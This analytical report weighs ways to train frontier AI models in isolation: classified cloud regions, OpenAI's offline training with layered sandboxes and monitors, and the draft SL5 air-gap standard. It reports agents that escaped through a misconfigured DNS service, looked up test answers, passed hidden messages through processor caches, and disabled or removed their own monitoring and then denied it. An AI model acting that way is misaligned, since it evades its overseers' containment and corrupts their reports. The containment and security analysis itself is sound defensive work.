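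After C2S, the government stopped relying on a single supplier. In 2020 the CIA awarded the follow-on contract, C2E, to AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. Contracting documents suggested it could be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded its equivalent, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The companies compete for individual orders under both contracts, so none has a guaranteed share. In mid-2026 AWS offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, through October 2030, to move more of their work to its cloud under C2E.

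These contracts gave the companies a reason to build isolated regions, because a customer with a large budget would use them for many years. A developer that wants an air-gapped site for one training run cannot offer a cloud company the same assurance.

### How a classified region works

A classified region has its own buildings, servers, storage, cables, accounts and login system. AWS puts its Secret regions and its Top Secret regions in two separate "partitions", and an account from the public cloud does not work in either. Software written to use the addresses of AWS's public services will fail there until someone changes it.

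Employees with security clearances run the equipment. Most of the engineers who write the cloud software work outside the region and cannot log in when something breaks. They have to describe the fix to a cleared colleague or send in a corrected package. Machine failures often interrupt training runs, so the developer would need its own cleared engineers who understand the training software.

Before an agency can use a region, the government has to accredit it, and several sets of rules apply:

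- Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 covers the computer systems. A senior official reviews the evidence on a system's security, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs an authorisation to operate. Much of the evidence concerns controls from a catalogue that NIST publishes, SP 800-53.
- ICD 705, the SCIF standard, covers the rooms and buildings.
- Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Pentagon's level for cloud services that hold information up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants a provisional authorisation, which military customers can then rely on.

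Microsoft needed authorisation under the first two for its Top Secret regions, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2021). AWS's Secret region has approval under ICD 503 and IL6. Officials use these rules to assess how well a system protects government information from unauthorised people. An official who authorises a cloud service under ICD 503 has not considered whether an AI agent in training could break out of its sandbox, or whether the boundary would stop several terabytes of weights from leaving. A developer could reuse the evidence on locks, guards, vetting and access logs, but would have to make the case for containment separately.

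New software also has to cross the boundary. The cloud company writes and tests it on ordinary networks, brings a copy across, checks it and has cleared staff install it. Customers do much the same with their own applications. Microsoft promotes its regions as a place where teams can "build low and deploy high", meaning that they develop an application in a less protected cloud and then move the finished version up. This suits a payroll system or a map viewer, but training a frontier model is harder to split this way because researchers keep changing the code as they watch the results, which would be inside the air-gapped region.

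The extra steps leave the classified regions with fewer services. In August 2021, Azure Government Secret had 73 services and the new Top Secret cloud had just over 60, while Microsoft advertised more than 200 in its public cloud. AWS's Secret region opened with a first group of authorised services, and AWS later announced approval for 11 more. The region's third-party software marketplace opened with 170 products from 30 vendors, according to AWS, while the public marketplace had thousands. Most of these figures are several years old, so the gap in late 2026 may be smaller.

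Outside suppliers still struggle to meet the security requirements, however. AWS has extended its partner support programme to the Secret and Top Secret clouds because companies with useful AI products were having trouble with the overlapping security frameworks. A frontier developer uses many outside packages for scheduling, monitoring and data handling, and each would need to pass the same checks or be replaced by something already available inside the region.

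The delay is clearest for AI models. A version of GPT-4 reached Microsoft's air-gapped cloud in May 2024, 14 months after the model's public release. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-4o, within a week of that news.

### Cut off from the internet but joined to classified networks

A classified region has no connection to the public internet, but it does connect to other networks. Microsoft describes its Top Secret regions as natively connected to classified networks and also sells private high-capacity lines into them. AWS sells similar lines into its Secret region under the name Direct Connect. Analysts and officers all over the world need these links to reach the regions from their own desks.

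Sometimes the whole purpose of a government cloud is to connect people. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, opened a cloud with AWS for nuclear design information up to the Secret level. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reports that it will connect the agency's scattered laboratories, plants and production sites and let them share engineering and simulation tools. The NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, which Hammond thought might run his air-gapped data centres. Linking sites that used to work more separately is almost the opposite of what he had in mind.

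Under a strict definition, the air gap surrounds the whole classified network, of which the region is one part. Even this larger boundary is not completely closed, because classified networks exchange some data with less protected ones through cross-domain solutions.

This matters for theft because many people already have access to the network. Microsoft's GPT-4 service alone was open in principle to as many as 10,000 intelligence staff, according to the University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis*. The cloud software keeps accounts apart, so they could not simply open another customer's files, but a spy among them would still be much better placed than a hacker on the public internet.

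For containment, the connections are a more serious problem. If a model in a classified region got out through an internal service, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, it would reach networks that carry military plans and intelligence reports. The public would be safer from that model, but the government might consider this a very bad trade. A training cluster in such a region would therefore need another boundary to separate it from the classified network as well. The developer would still have to do most of the work of designing an isolated site.

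### Which AI models have run on classified networks

Nearly all the AI work that governments and companies have reported from the classified networks is inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of data. Training from scratch produces a new model and needs far more computation than either inference or fine-tuning.

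Microsoft designed its May 2024 installation of GPT-4 for inference. The model was static, so it could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them. This kept one agency's secrets from becoming part of a model that another agency's staff would use. William Chappell, Microsoft's technology chief for strategic missions, said his team had spent 18 months on the project, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft Unveils Generative AI Tool for Intelligence Community; William Chappell Quoted* (2024). Fortune noted that the CIA had introduced its own chatbot in 2023, but only for unclassified work.

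If a skilled team needed 18 months to install a finished model, a training site would presumably take longer. But later installations should have been quicker, because Microsoft had already solved many of the problems. By April 2025 Microsoft had turned the one-off project into a regular product and announced that its Azure OpenAI Service was authorised at every US classification level.

Anthropic's Claude models reached classified networks through the data-analysis company Palantir. In November 2024, the two companies announced that they would offer Claude in Palantir's IL6 environment on AWS. Claude later became part of Maven, the military's system for combining surveillance, maps and other intelligence. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the armed forces used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in the operation against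 the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. These uses were demanding, but they involved inference rather than training.

The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS to put their systems on its IL6 and IL7 networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). IL7 is a label for networks above the Secret level. TechSpot also lists Oracle. An agreement is weak evidence that a company's model is running on these networks, since Reflection, a start-up, had one before it had released a model.

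*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that about 90 per cent of the military's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September 2026. All the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was speaking during a lawsuit with Anthropic, so his account of the users' preferences deserves some caution. The speed of the move shows that once a region has the computers and the approvals, replacing one finished model with another takes months rather than years.

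*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, added Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini on 31 August 2026. The approval covers unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), so it doesn't show what runs behind the air gap. One official complained to Vincent that the portal had no programming interface, so staff could not build agents with it. He said work that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes at home with a Claude subscription he paid for himself. If the government's unclassified service lags that far, a developer should check which agent tools a classified region supports before planning reinforcement learning there.

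### Fine-tuning plans and the missing evidence for training

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a copy of a finished model would be trained on the data in a data centre accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials first wanted to measure how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

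The Decoder reports the magazine's judgement that this was the first known sign that makers of large language models might train on classified data. Earlier projects had involved older image-recognition models. The new plan is for fine-tuning, since each model would already have its general abilities.

A model trained this way could also never return to ordinary use, because it might repeat parts of a surveillance report to anyone who asked the right question. The government would therefore have to treat its weights as secret. That is acceptable for a military tool, but a commercial developer wants to take the finished model out and sell it.

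Salesforce offers a platform that uses Nvidia's open Nemotron models to train, tune and run specialised models inside a customer's own security boundary, including at classified and air-gapped sites, according to Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026). AWS plans to give agencies more access to SageMaker, its training service, across its classified regions. These descriptions come from the vendors themselves, and both services are for agencies adapting models to their own work.

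OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, shows why the military wants custom versions. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) published a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. A developer could meet such a request by fine-tuning an existing model, and could do much of that work outside the classified network, because teaching a model to refuse less does not necessarily require secret data.

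There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch in a classified region. A secret project is possible and would leave little trace in the press, but it would be hard to hide completely because it would need tens of thousands of scarce chips, a large power supply and a team of researchers whose departure AI companies would notice. The Pentagon has also spent 2026 signing agreements for commercial models and moving its classified work between them, which suggests the government has no frontier model of its own.

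A frontier training run could succeed in these regions despite the lack of a precedent, since nothing about a classified building would prevent offline pretraining. But as far as outsiders can tell, no one has tested the difficult parts of frontier training there, such as keeping a very large cluster working and running reinforcement learning with thousands of agents.

### Capacity compared with the largest AI sites

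AWS and Microsoft do not publish the number of AI chips in their classified regions, so their expansion plans are the best guide to scale. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The new data centres would provide nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, and Amazon expected to break ground in 2026. This is Amazon's own investment, not a government contract, and the company could spend less if demand falls short.

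Washington Technology and MeriTalk both reported that Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, still described 1.3 gigawatts as the goal at the end of June 2026. Neither says how much capacity has already been built. Anyone who needs computing power in 2026 or 2027 therefore has reason to treat the 1.3 gigawatts as a plan.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). Amazon's figure is larger, but it covers three groups of regions: Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud. GovCloud handles unclassified government work and has no air gap. Amazon has not published how the power is divided among the groups. An equal split would give each about 430 megawatts, less than half the power of Colossus 2, and that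 share might be spread over two regions in different parts of the country.

Agencies will also want the new computers for their own work. A cloud operator makes money by dividing a region's machines among many customers, but it would have to reserve a large block of them for a single training run, for weeks or months.

Amazon and Nvidia later announced plans to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, for government work at IL6 and above. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, about a sixth as many, so a classified cluster of this size could probably reproduce a leading model of 2024 if the chips are close enough together. The installation would be small by 2026 standards. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, it would draw about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of what Colossus 2 draws. AWS plans to add 20 times as many Nvidia GPUs to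 its worldwide infrastructure in 2027 and 2028.

Amazon's figures of $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts work out to roughly $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost around $36 billion, about 60 times the value of C2S, the $600 million contract that started the classified cloud. Either the government would have to spend on that much larger scale, or a developer would have to provide most of the money.

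Size is the easiest of these problems to solve, since Amazon evidently believes it can build large classified sites if the government wants them. For now, the planned capacity suits the uses the Pentagon has announced. Inference and fine-tuning can run on small groups of chips in several places, so they do not need a single site as large as Colossus 2.

### Who may use a region, and whether a developer could rent one

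The first users were intelligence agencies. When the Secret region opened in 2017, other parts of the government could join if they had their own contract and access to a Secret-level network, according to ITPro's *AWS stores US spy agency data in Secret Region*. AWS now lists research centres and private industry among the users of its Top Secret cloud, but as "mission partners", meaning they use it to work for the government.

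Private companies gained more direct access to these regions on 30 June 2026, when AWS launched Secret Cloud for Industry. Contractors can now use AWS's machines for classified work that they own, where previously they generally had to build their own computer rooms. The service is in the Secret-East region, and customers pay for what they use. Amazon says a new environment takes days to set up instead of months. The first customer was Northrop Grumman, which makes military aircraft and missiles.

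Amazon's descriptions don't make fully clear how separate customers are from one another. Amazon promises a "physically and logically isolated environment", while MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives* quotes Levy as offering contractors "their own tenancy" within the Secret region. A tenancy usually means a separate account on shared infrastructure. A developer worried about theft by another customer, or about its model reaching another customer's systems, should ask which servers, switches and storage it would have to itself.

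Most AI developers could not sign up for these regions. Customers must belong to the National Industrial Security Program, under which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency supervises companies that hold classified information. To join, a company normally needs a government sponsor with classified work for it to do, and must show that no foreign owner can influence that work. It also needs its own secure facility to connect from. Its staff need clearances, which are generally open only to US citizens, and many leading AI researchers are not US citizens.

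Another obstacle is that the service is for classified workloads, and a commercial model trained on public web pages is not classified. A government agency could sponsor the run and declare it classified, but then the weights would be government secrets until an official released them. The developer might not be allowed to sell a model it had spent billions of dollars on.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* describes a circular problem for companies new to classified work. They hesitate to pay for secure facilities without a contract, but contracting officers prefer companies that already have the facilities, because accreditation takes so long. This is less of a problem for OpenAI, Google and SpaceX than for a start-up, since they already have agreements with the Pentagon. But an agreement to supply a model for military use does not include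 the right to train the company's next model on the government's computers.

A plan announced in July 2026 comes closer to what a frontier developer would want. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents computing power to several of the biggest AI developers, will put its AI cloud inside SCIFs, and the defence contractor Leidos will handle accreditation and security. CoreWeave has experience with large training clusters, which ordinary government cloud operators may lack. Constantin sees clearance as the main constraint, rather than chip supply. The intended customers are again intelligence and defence agencies, so a private developer would still need one of them to grant it access.

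Even a developer with a sponsor would depend on the government's continued goodwill. Amazon listed Claude among the models for its expanded government regions in November 2025. Four months later the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and as of September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington had not yet ruled on one of the cases. The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other finished models were available, but a developer halfway through a training run would have far more trouble replacing its data centre.

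## Training without internet access on a network that is not air-gapped

A developer that cannot or does not want to use a classified region can start with the clusters it already has. It cuts only the model off from the internet and keeps the network, so engineers can still log in from their desks. This is the cheapest form of isolation and the quickest to introduce. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, gives the fullest public example. OpenAI applies stricter limits in research than in its products because a model in development may not have finished its safety training, and because researchers deliberately put it under adverse conditions.

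### A stored copy of the web

Agents in reinforcement learning have to practise searching, browsing and operating software, so OpenAI saved a large amount of web content and built an index to search it. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) calls this a "fake internet", but explains that only the connection is fake, since the pages can come from real sites. An agent types a query, gets a list of stored pages and opens one without any request reaching the original site. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* adds that the offline environment includes a message board where agents can work together.

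Researchers had already built similar environments. Huxiu mentions WebArena, a set of working websites that a lab can host on its own machines to test agents. OpenAI's version is notable mainly because the company uses it for all its frontier reinforcement learning.

A stored copy of the web has gaps, however. OpenAI offers its customers a separate search feature that also uses indexed and cached pages, and on its help page OpenAI recommends live search or uploaded documents for tasks that need up-to-the-minute information or a particular page. The search may fail if that page is not stored. A copy used for training will have similar gaps. Saving pages works for articles but not for applications, because a booking form does nothing without a working program to accept the booking. The developer has to build or host such a program for every kind of application it wants the model to learn.

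These gaps affect safety as well as the quality of training. If an agent is rewarded for finding an answer that the stored web does not contain, it has an incentive to look for a way to reach the internet. Developers can reduce this incentive by checking that each task is solvable with the stored material, or by rewarding the agent for reporting that it found nothing.

### Permissions and layers of containment

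Agents can still use a browser, run code and operate a computer. Each task has its own permissions, which determine the tools, files and services the agent can use. Agents meant to cooperate can share specified resources, and OpenAI keeps everything else separate.

OpenAI had good reason to limit communication between agents. Besides using an unauthorised message board in July, its agents had contacted one another through obscure public websites, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. An approved message board lets agents practise teamwork and lets staff read their messages in one place. Agents may still use other channels, and in later tests OpenAI's agents passed messages between isolated machines through the cache (small, fast memory) of a shared processor.

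Several layers enforce the permissions. *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (Huxiu and Diario TI, 2026) describes the main ones, and the last column of the table below gives a general weakness of each.

| Layer | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted container | Limits the files and programs that the agent's code can use | A flaw in the operating system lets code out |
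| Lightweight virtual machine | Gives the code its own operating system, separate from the physical server's | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine exposes the server |
| Traffic filters and network segments | Limit which machines and services the server can contact | A permitted service passes messages on to a forbidden one |
| Identity controls | Limit what each person or program can do | An account has more permissions than it needs, or someone steals it |
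| Monitoring | Alerts staff and can stop a run | It reacts only after an attempt has begun |

Suppose an agent writes a program that tries to read a file outside its task. The container shows the program only the approved folder. If the program breaks out of the container, it is still inside the virtual machine, and it needs a second, different flaw to reach the physical server. From there, it still has to find a permitted connection to the outside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. The company was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing accounts' permanent permissions.

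The same post describes the monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to disable safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the initial detection, so the other layers have to contain it for at least that long.

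OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computation it covers. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from strengthening its environments, because it had to review or change each type of work before allowing it to resume. This option is expensive, though less so than a separate physical network.

### The connections that remain

OpenAI does not claim to have an air gap. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that researchers still run their experiments remotely.

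After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Metrics services collect figures on a run's progress and the machines' health, logging services record what happened, and authentication services verify the identity of people and programs. None of these services is meant to give an agent internet access, but OpenAI's own red-team agents (models instructed to attack its defences) found weaknesses in almost all of them that gave the agents limited access. OpenAI says it has since patched these weaknesses.

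The risk comes from services that can reach both the agent and the outside world. An agent with no direct route to the internet may still get an internal service to forward its requests. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service in July, and a model got out through a different service in September. Checking only the agent's own connections would have missed both routes, so a developer should list every service that an agent can contact, then everything that each of those services can contact. The developer could also run its own copies of these services inside the boundary, which costs more but leaves fewer connections to defend.

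### The escape of 20 September

The September incident began during an ordinary search exercise in which an internal research model had to identify who wrote a blog post from biographical clues. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, says the search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent tried to contact other search engines directly, but the network blocked those requests. The agent then guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information. It found the test's questions in the stored copy of the web, downloaded them and searched them for the answer. Such a copy can thus contain the answers to exercises agents are meant to solve with it, and the developer has to remove them.

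When that failed too, the agent began testing the network. It found that the Domain Name System (DNS) service, which looks up the network addresses of websites, was misconfigured and could forward queries to the public internet. The agent used this service to reach an outside chatbot and sent it a question about the capital of France. The correct answer confirmed that the route worked. The agent then sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from the task. Four were about how to get wider access to the web.

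Monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged the alert about three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. Clubic describes the alert as a highest-priority alert, for which the August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

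OpenAI said its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and although the second was correct, detecting an escape gives little protection unless someone ends it. The network also fell short of the August goal that no single failure should open a route to the internet, because one misconfigured service opened one. OpenAI had only started to introduce those requirements in August, so the September network may not have met all of them.

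The agent appears to have done little harm, since it exchanged a few messages with a chatbot and attacked nobody. But a limited connection can be a step towards a wider one, as the agent's last four questions show. OpenAI's stated rule is that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". An inspector should ask whether the company would count a narrow channel like this one as a breach, because "arbitrary" could be read to exclude such channels.

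OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models. It resumed frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. By then it had limited DNS queries to approved addresses and request types, and had added blocks at two independent layers. It says either block would have prevented the escape. It will not resume training the model involved, although it says the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

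The agent was already using the offline web on 20 September, and the DNS service was its only way out. Some reports, including Clubic's, wrongly present the offline web as OpenAI's response to this incident. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says it built the offline world before a model found a way outside it. This option therefore failed to contain the agent in September. The stronger version has been in use since 1 October, which is too short a time to tell how much better it is.

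### Anthropic's limits on live internet access

Anthropic's earlier restriction removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations, according to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, Clubic and TechCentral.ie. Punto Informatico says the restriction applied to training, which appears to be a mistake. OpenAI's rule covers all frontier training and most evaluation, so by the first three accounts, Anthropic's is stricter for evaluation but does not cover training.

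The two companies also faced somewhat different problems. In September OpenAI's model broke out of an environment that was supposed to be offline. Anthropic described cases in which models misused websites during its evaluations by exploiting weaknesses, getting around access limits and submitting forms they should not have. In one case reported by ynet, Claude had to carry out a scientific analysis with a tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, Claude found a weakness in the site and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. Anthropic said that the cases it described had minimal actual effect, and that in most of them the model had looked for a way around an obstacle instead of stopping.

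The university case is a good argument for removing live access even if a developer trusts its sandbox. The task directed Claude to the university's website, so blocking every unapproved site would not have helped. With a stored copy or a locally hosted version of the tool, the same behaviour would have damaged only Anthropic's machines, and researchers could still have studied that behaviour.

TechCentral.ie writes that other leading companies are also tightening their security, but Anthropic is its only example. Press accounts of OpenAI's announcement do not mention a similar step by Google, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta have also reported incidents, so they have much the same reason to act.

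### What this option leaves open

Removing live internet access makes accidental damage to outsiders much less likely. An agent that becomes too persistent will usually attack a stored page or a practice server. It also has to get through several barriers to reach anyone else, which gives monitors more chances to notice it.

A state could still steal the weights through the remote access that OpenAI has kept for its engineers, or by attacking one of the services with an outside connection. This option therefore cannot meet RAND's level 5, however carefully a developer configures it.

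OpenAI has used separate measures against theft, some of which predate the offline web. In July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported, citing a Financial Times article, that the company kept internal systems offline unless internet access was explicitly approved. It had also introduced biometric checks, stricter entry rules at data centres and a rule that employees could discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it. These measures make theft harder, but the company has not shown that they would stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. They also do little against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a public model's answers. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this, and isolating the training cluster would not prevent it.

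Training without internet access does not cover a developer's internal use of its models. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary programming work for staff, Clubic reports. One, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, turned off alerts to the security team. The other, based on GPT-6 Astra, removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI said both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had read ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. An offline web would not have prevented this, because the agents were changing the company's own code. A developer should keep the monitoring software where no agent can edit it, in internal work as well as in training.

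Offline training also postpones the model's first contact with real websites. Customers will expect a released agent to browse the live web, so OpenAI eventually has to give the model access. Waiting is useful because the model will have finished its safety training by then. But it will also be more capable than it was early in training, and staff will have seen how it behaves only on stored pages. A cautious developer would open access gradually, starting with a short list of sites whose owners have agreed to the test.

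### When OpenAI might restore access

OpenAI says it will train without internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it did not describe what those safeguards would be. The policy was still in force on 18 November 2026, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again described training without live internet access, behind sandboxes, virtual machines and controls at the edges of its network and cloud accounts.

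OpenAI based the decision on the state of alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), its monitoring systems and the security of the internet's infrastructure, which gives some idea of what would have to change. The company can improve its own monitoring. After September, the obvious test is whether a serious alert stops a run without waiting for a person. Progress in alignment is harder to measure. Internet security depends on millions of other organisations, many of which are slow to fix known flaws, and it could get worse as models get better at finding new ones.

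OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Those documents could sensibly include the conditions for restoring internet access, such as a maximum time for stopping a run and a minimum period without an escape. Until OpenAI publishes such conditions, it can relax the rule whenever it judges its safeguards good enough, and outsiders will have no standard for checking that judgement.

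## Designing a fully air-gapped training site

OpenAI's offline training keeps agents off the web but lets engineers log in remotely, so a capable state could still steal the weights through an engineer's account. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed public design for a site that might withstand such an attack. The SL5 Task Force released it as version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit founded a year earlier, and its technical track includes about 100 people from AI companies, government and the data centre industry. The head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head of information security at Anthropic both contributed, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

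### The attacker, the deadline and the models to protect

The assumed attacker is the strongest on RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker might recruit an employee, tamper with chips in the factory, break into the building or pick up the radio signals that computers give off. Disconnecting the site from outside networks addresses only some of these threats, so most of the draft covers buildings, chips and people.

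The task force wants companies to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching to it within six months of deciding to do so, but it is not asking them to work at this level today. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on preparations that take years. The task force wrote it as a supplement to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and plans to base the full standard on the Pentagon's rules for Secret cloud services. A company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still have a lot to do to reach SL5.

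The main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research. The task force expects such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, listed how a company at this level could also serve customers among the unsolved problems.

The standard applies to "covered models", which are those that pass a capability threshold each company sets for itself. It also applies to research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, to incoming material that an attacker could poison, and to the models' answers, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

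### Two networks, one inside the other

The outer network, which the draft calls the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. Researchers do most of their daily work on it. The SL5 Network contains one or more Weight Enclaves, each an isolated network that holds covered models and every machine that reads their weights directly.

| Location | Work done there | Code that may run |
|---|---|---|
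| Weight Enclave | Training, fine-tuning and running covered models; studying their internal workings | Only code that the company has tested and signed |
| Rest of the SL5 Network | Writing and trying out code; experiments run by AI models; running less risky models | Unreviewed code, inside confined machines |
| Outside the air gap | Work that needs no access to protected information | Whatever the company's ordinary rules allow |

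Suppose a researcher wants to use a covered model to improve a training method. She types a request at a terminal on the SL5 Network, where she can use the model but not copy it, and the request passes through the enclave's boundary to the model. The model replies with a plan and some code, and the code runs on a confined machine outside the enclave. If the experiment works, the company tests the code, signs it cryptographically and sends it into the enclave for the next training run.

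The task force divided the site this way because neither set of rules would work everywhere. If all code needed testing and a signature, research would become extremely slow. If unreviewed code could run next to the weights, any one of thousands of experiments might contain a program that copied them.

The signing rule does slow down debugging. The task force bans interactive programming inside an enclave, so an engineer cannot log in to a machine there to investigate when a training run crashes. She has to work from the logs, write a fix outside, and wait while colleagues test and sign it. The draft sets no time limit for testing and signing, but a developer should set one, because the chips may sit idle until the fix is approved. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a cluster of 100,000 idle chips wastes $200,000 an hour.

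Reinforcement learning (RL) is hard to fit into this division. The model has to run inside the enclave, but the programs it writes during its tasks are new and unsigned, so they cannot run there. The draft does not specify where an agent's sandbox belongs during RL, but its rules imply that it would sit outside the enclave, with each command and result crossing the boundary. That traffic would share the enclave's limited outbound bandwidth, and the delays would add up over millions of tool calls. The alternative is to sign a sandbox program once and let it run the model's code inside the enclave, but then unreviewed code would again be running close to the weights. Anyone adopting the design would need to choose early, because RL is the stage that most needs both containment and tools.

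### Why each enclave has to stay in one facility

A company may have several enclaves in different places, but it may not connect them over a network, because a link fast enough to split training between two sites would also be fast enough for an attacker to steal a complete copy of the weights. Encryption would protect such a link against most attackers, but the task force is not sure it would stop a state. Data that exceeds the outbound limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks.

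A full air gap may make it impossible to spread one training run over several sites. At every training step, the chips calculate gradients, the corrections to be made to the weights, and combine them. For a model with 405 billion weights, like the largest Llama 3, a full set of gradients at two bytes each comes to about 810 gigabytes. Chips in one cluster can combine them in seconds, but couriers carrying disks between sites might manage one exchange a day. A three-month run would then combine its results across sites only about 90 times.

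As a speculative example, the task force suggests distributed RL in which sites exchange gradients once a day by disk. This suits RL better than pretraining because in RL the chips spend much of their time running the model on tasks rather than updating its weights. But each site's copy of the model would drift from the others during the day, and nobody has shown that a frontier model trained this way would be as good.

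A developer should therefore plan for a single site with enough power for its largest run. Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, shows that one site can be large enough for frontier training. But the developer can't add a second site when the first is full, and a saboteur could stop the whole run by damaging the single site's power or cooling.

The draft is not entirely clear about how large one facility may be. Big AI sites usually have several buildings, and the task force has not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. But its rules for protecting enclave traffic between buildings suggest that a campus could qualify. A developer should get a clear answer before buying land.

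### Walls, shielding and cables

All equipment on the SL5 Network, including terminals in remote offices, must be in a "Red Zone", a space built to the relevant parts of ICD 705, the standard for SCIFs. Areas with no network path to protected information are "Black Zones", and one building can contain both.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form an unbroken barrier, with sound insulation against eavesdropping and no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. If secret material is outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

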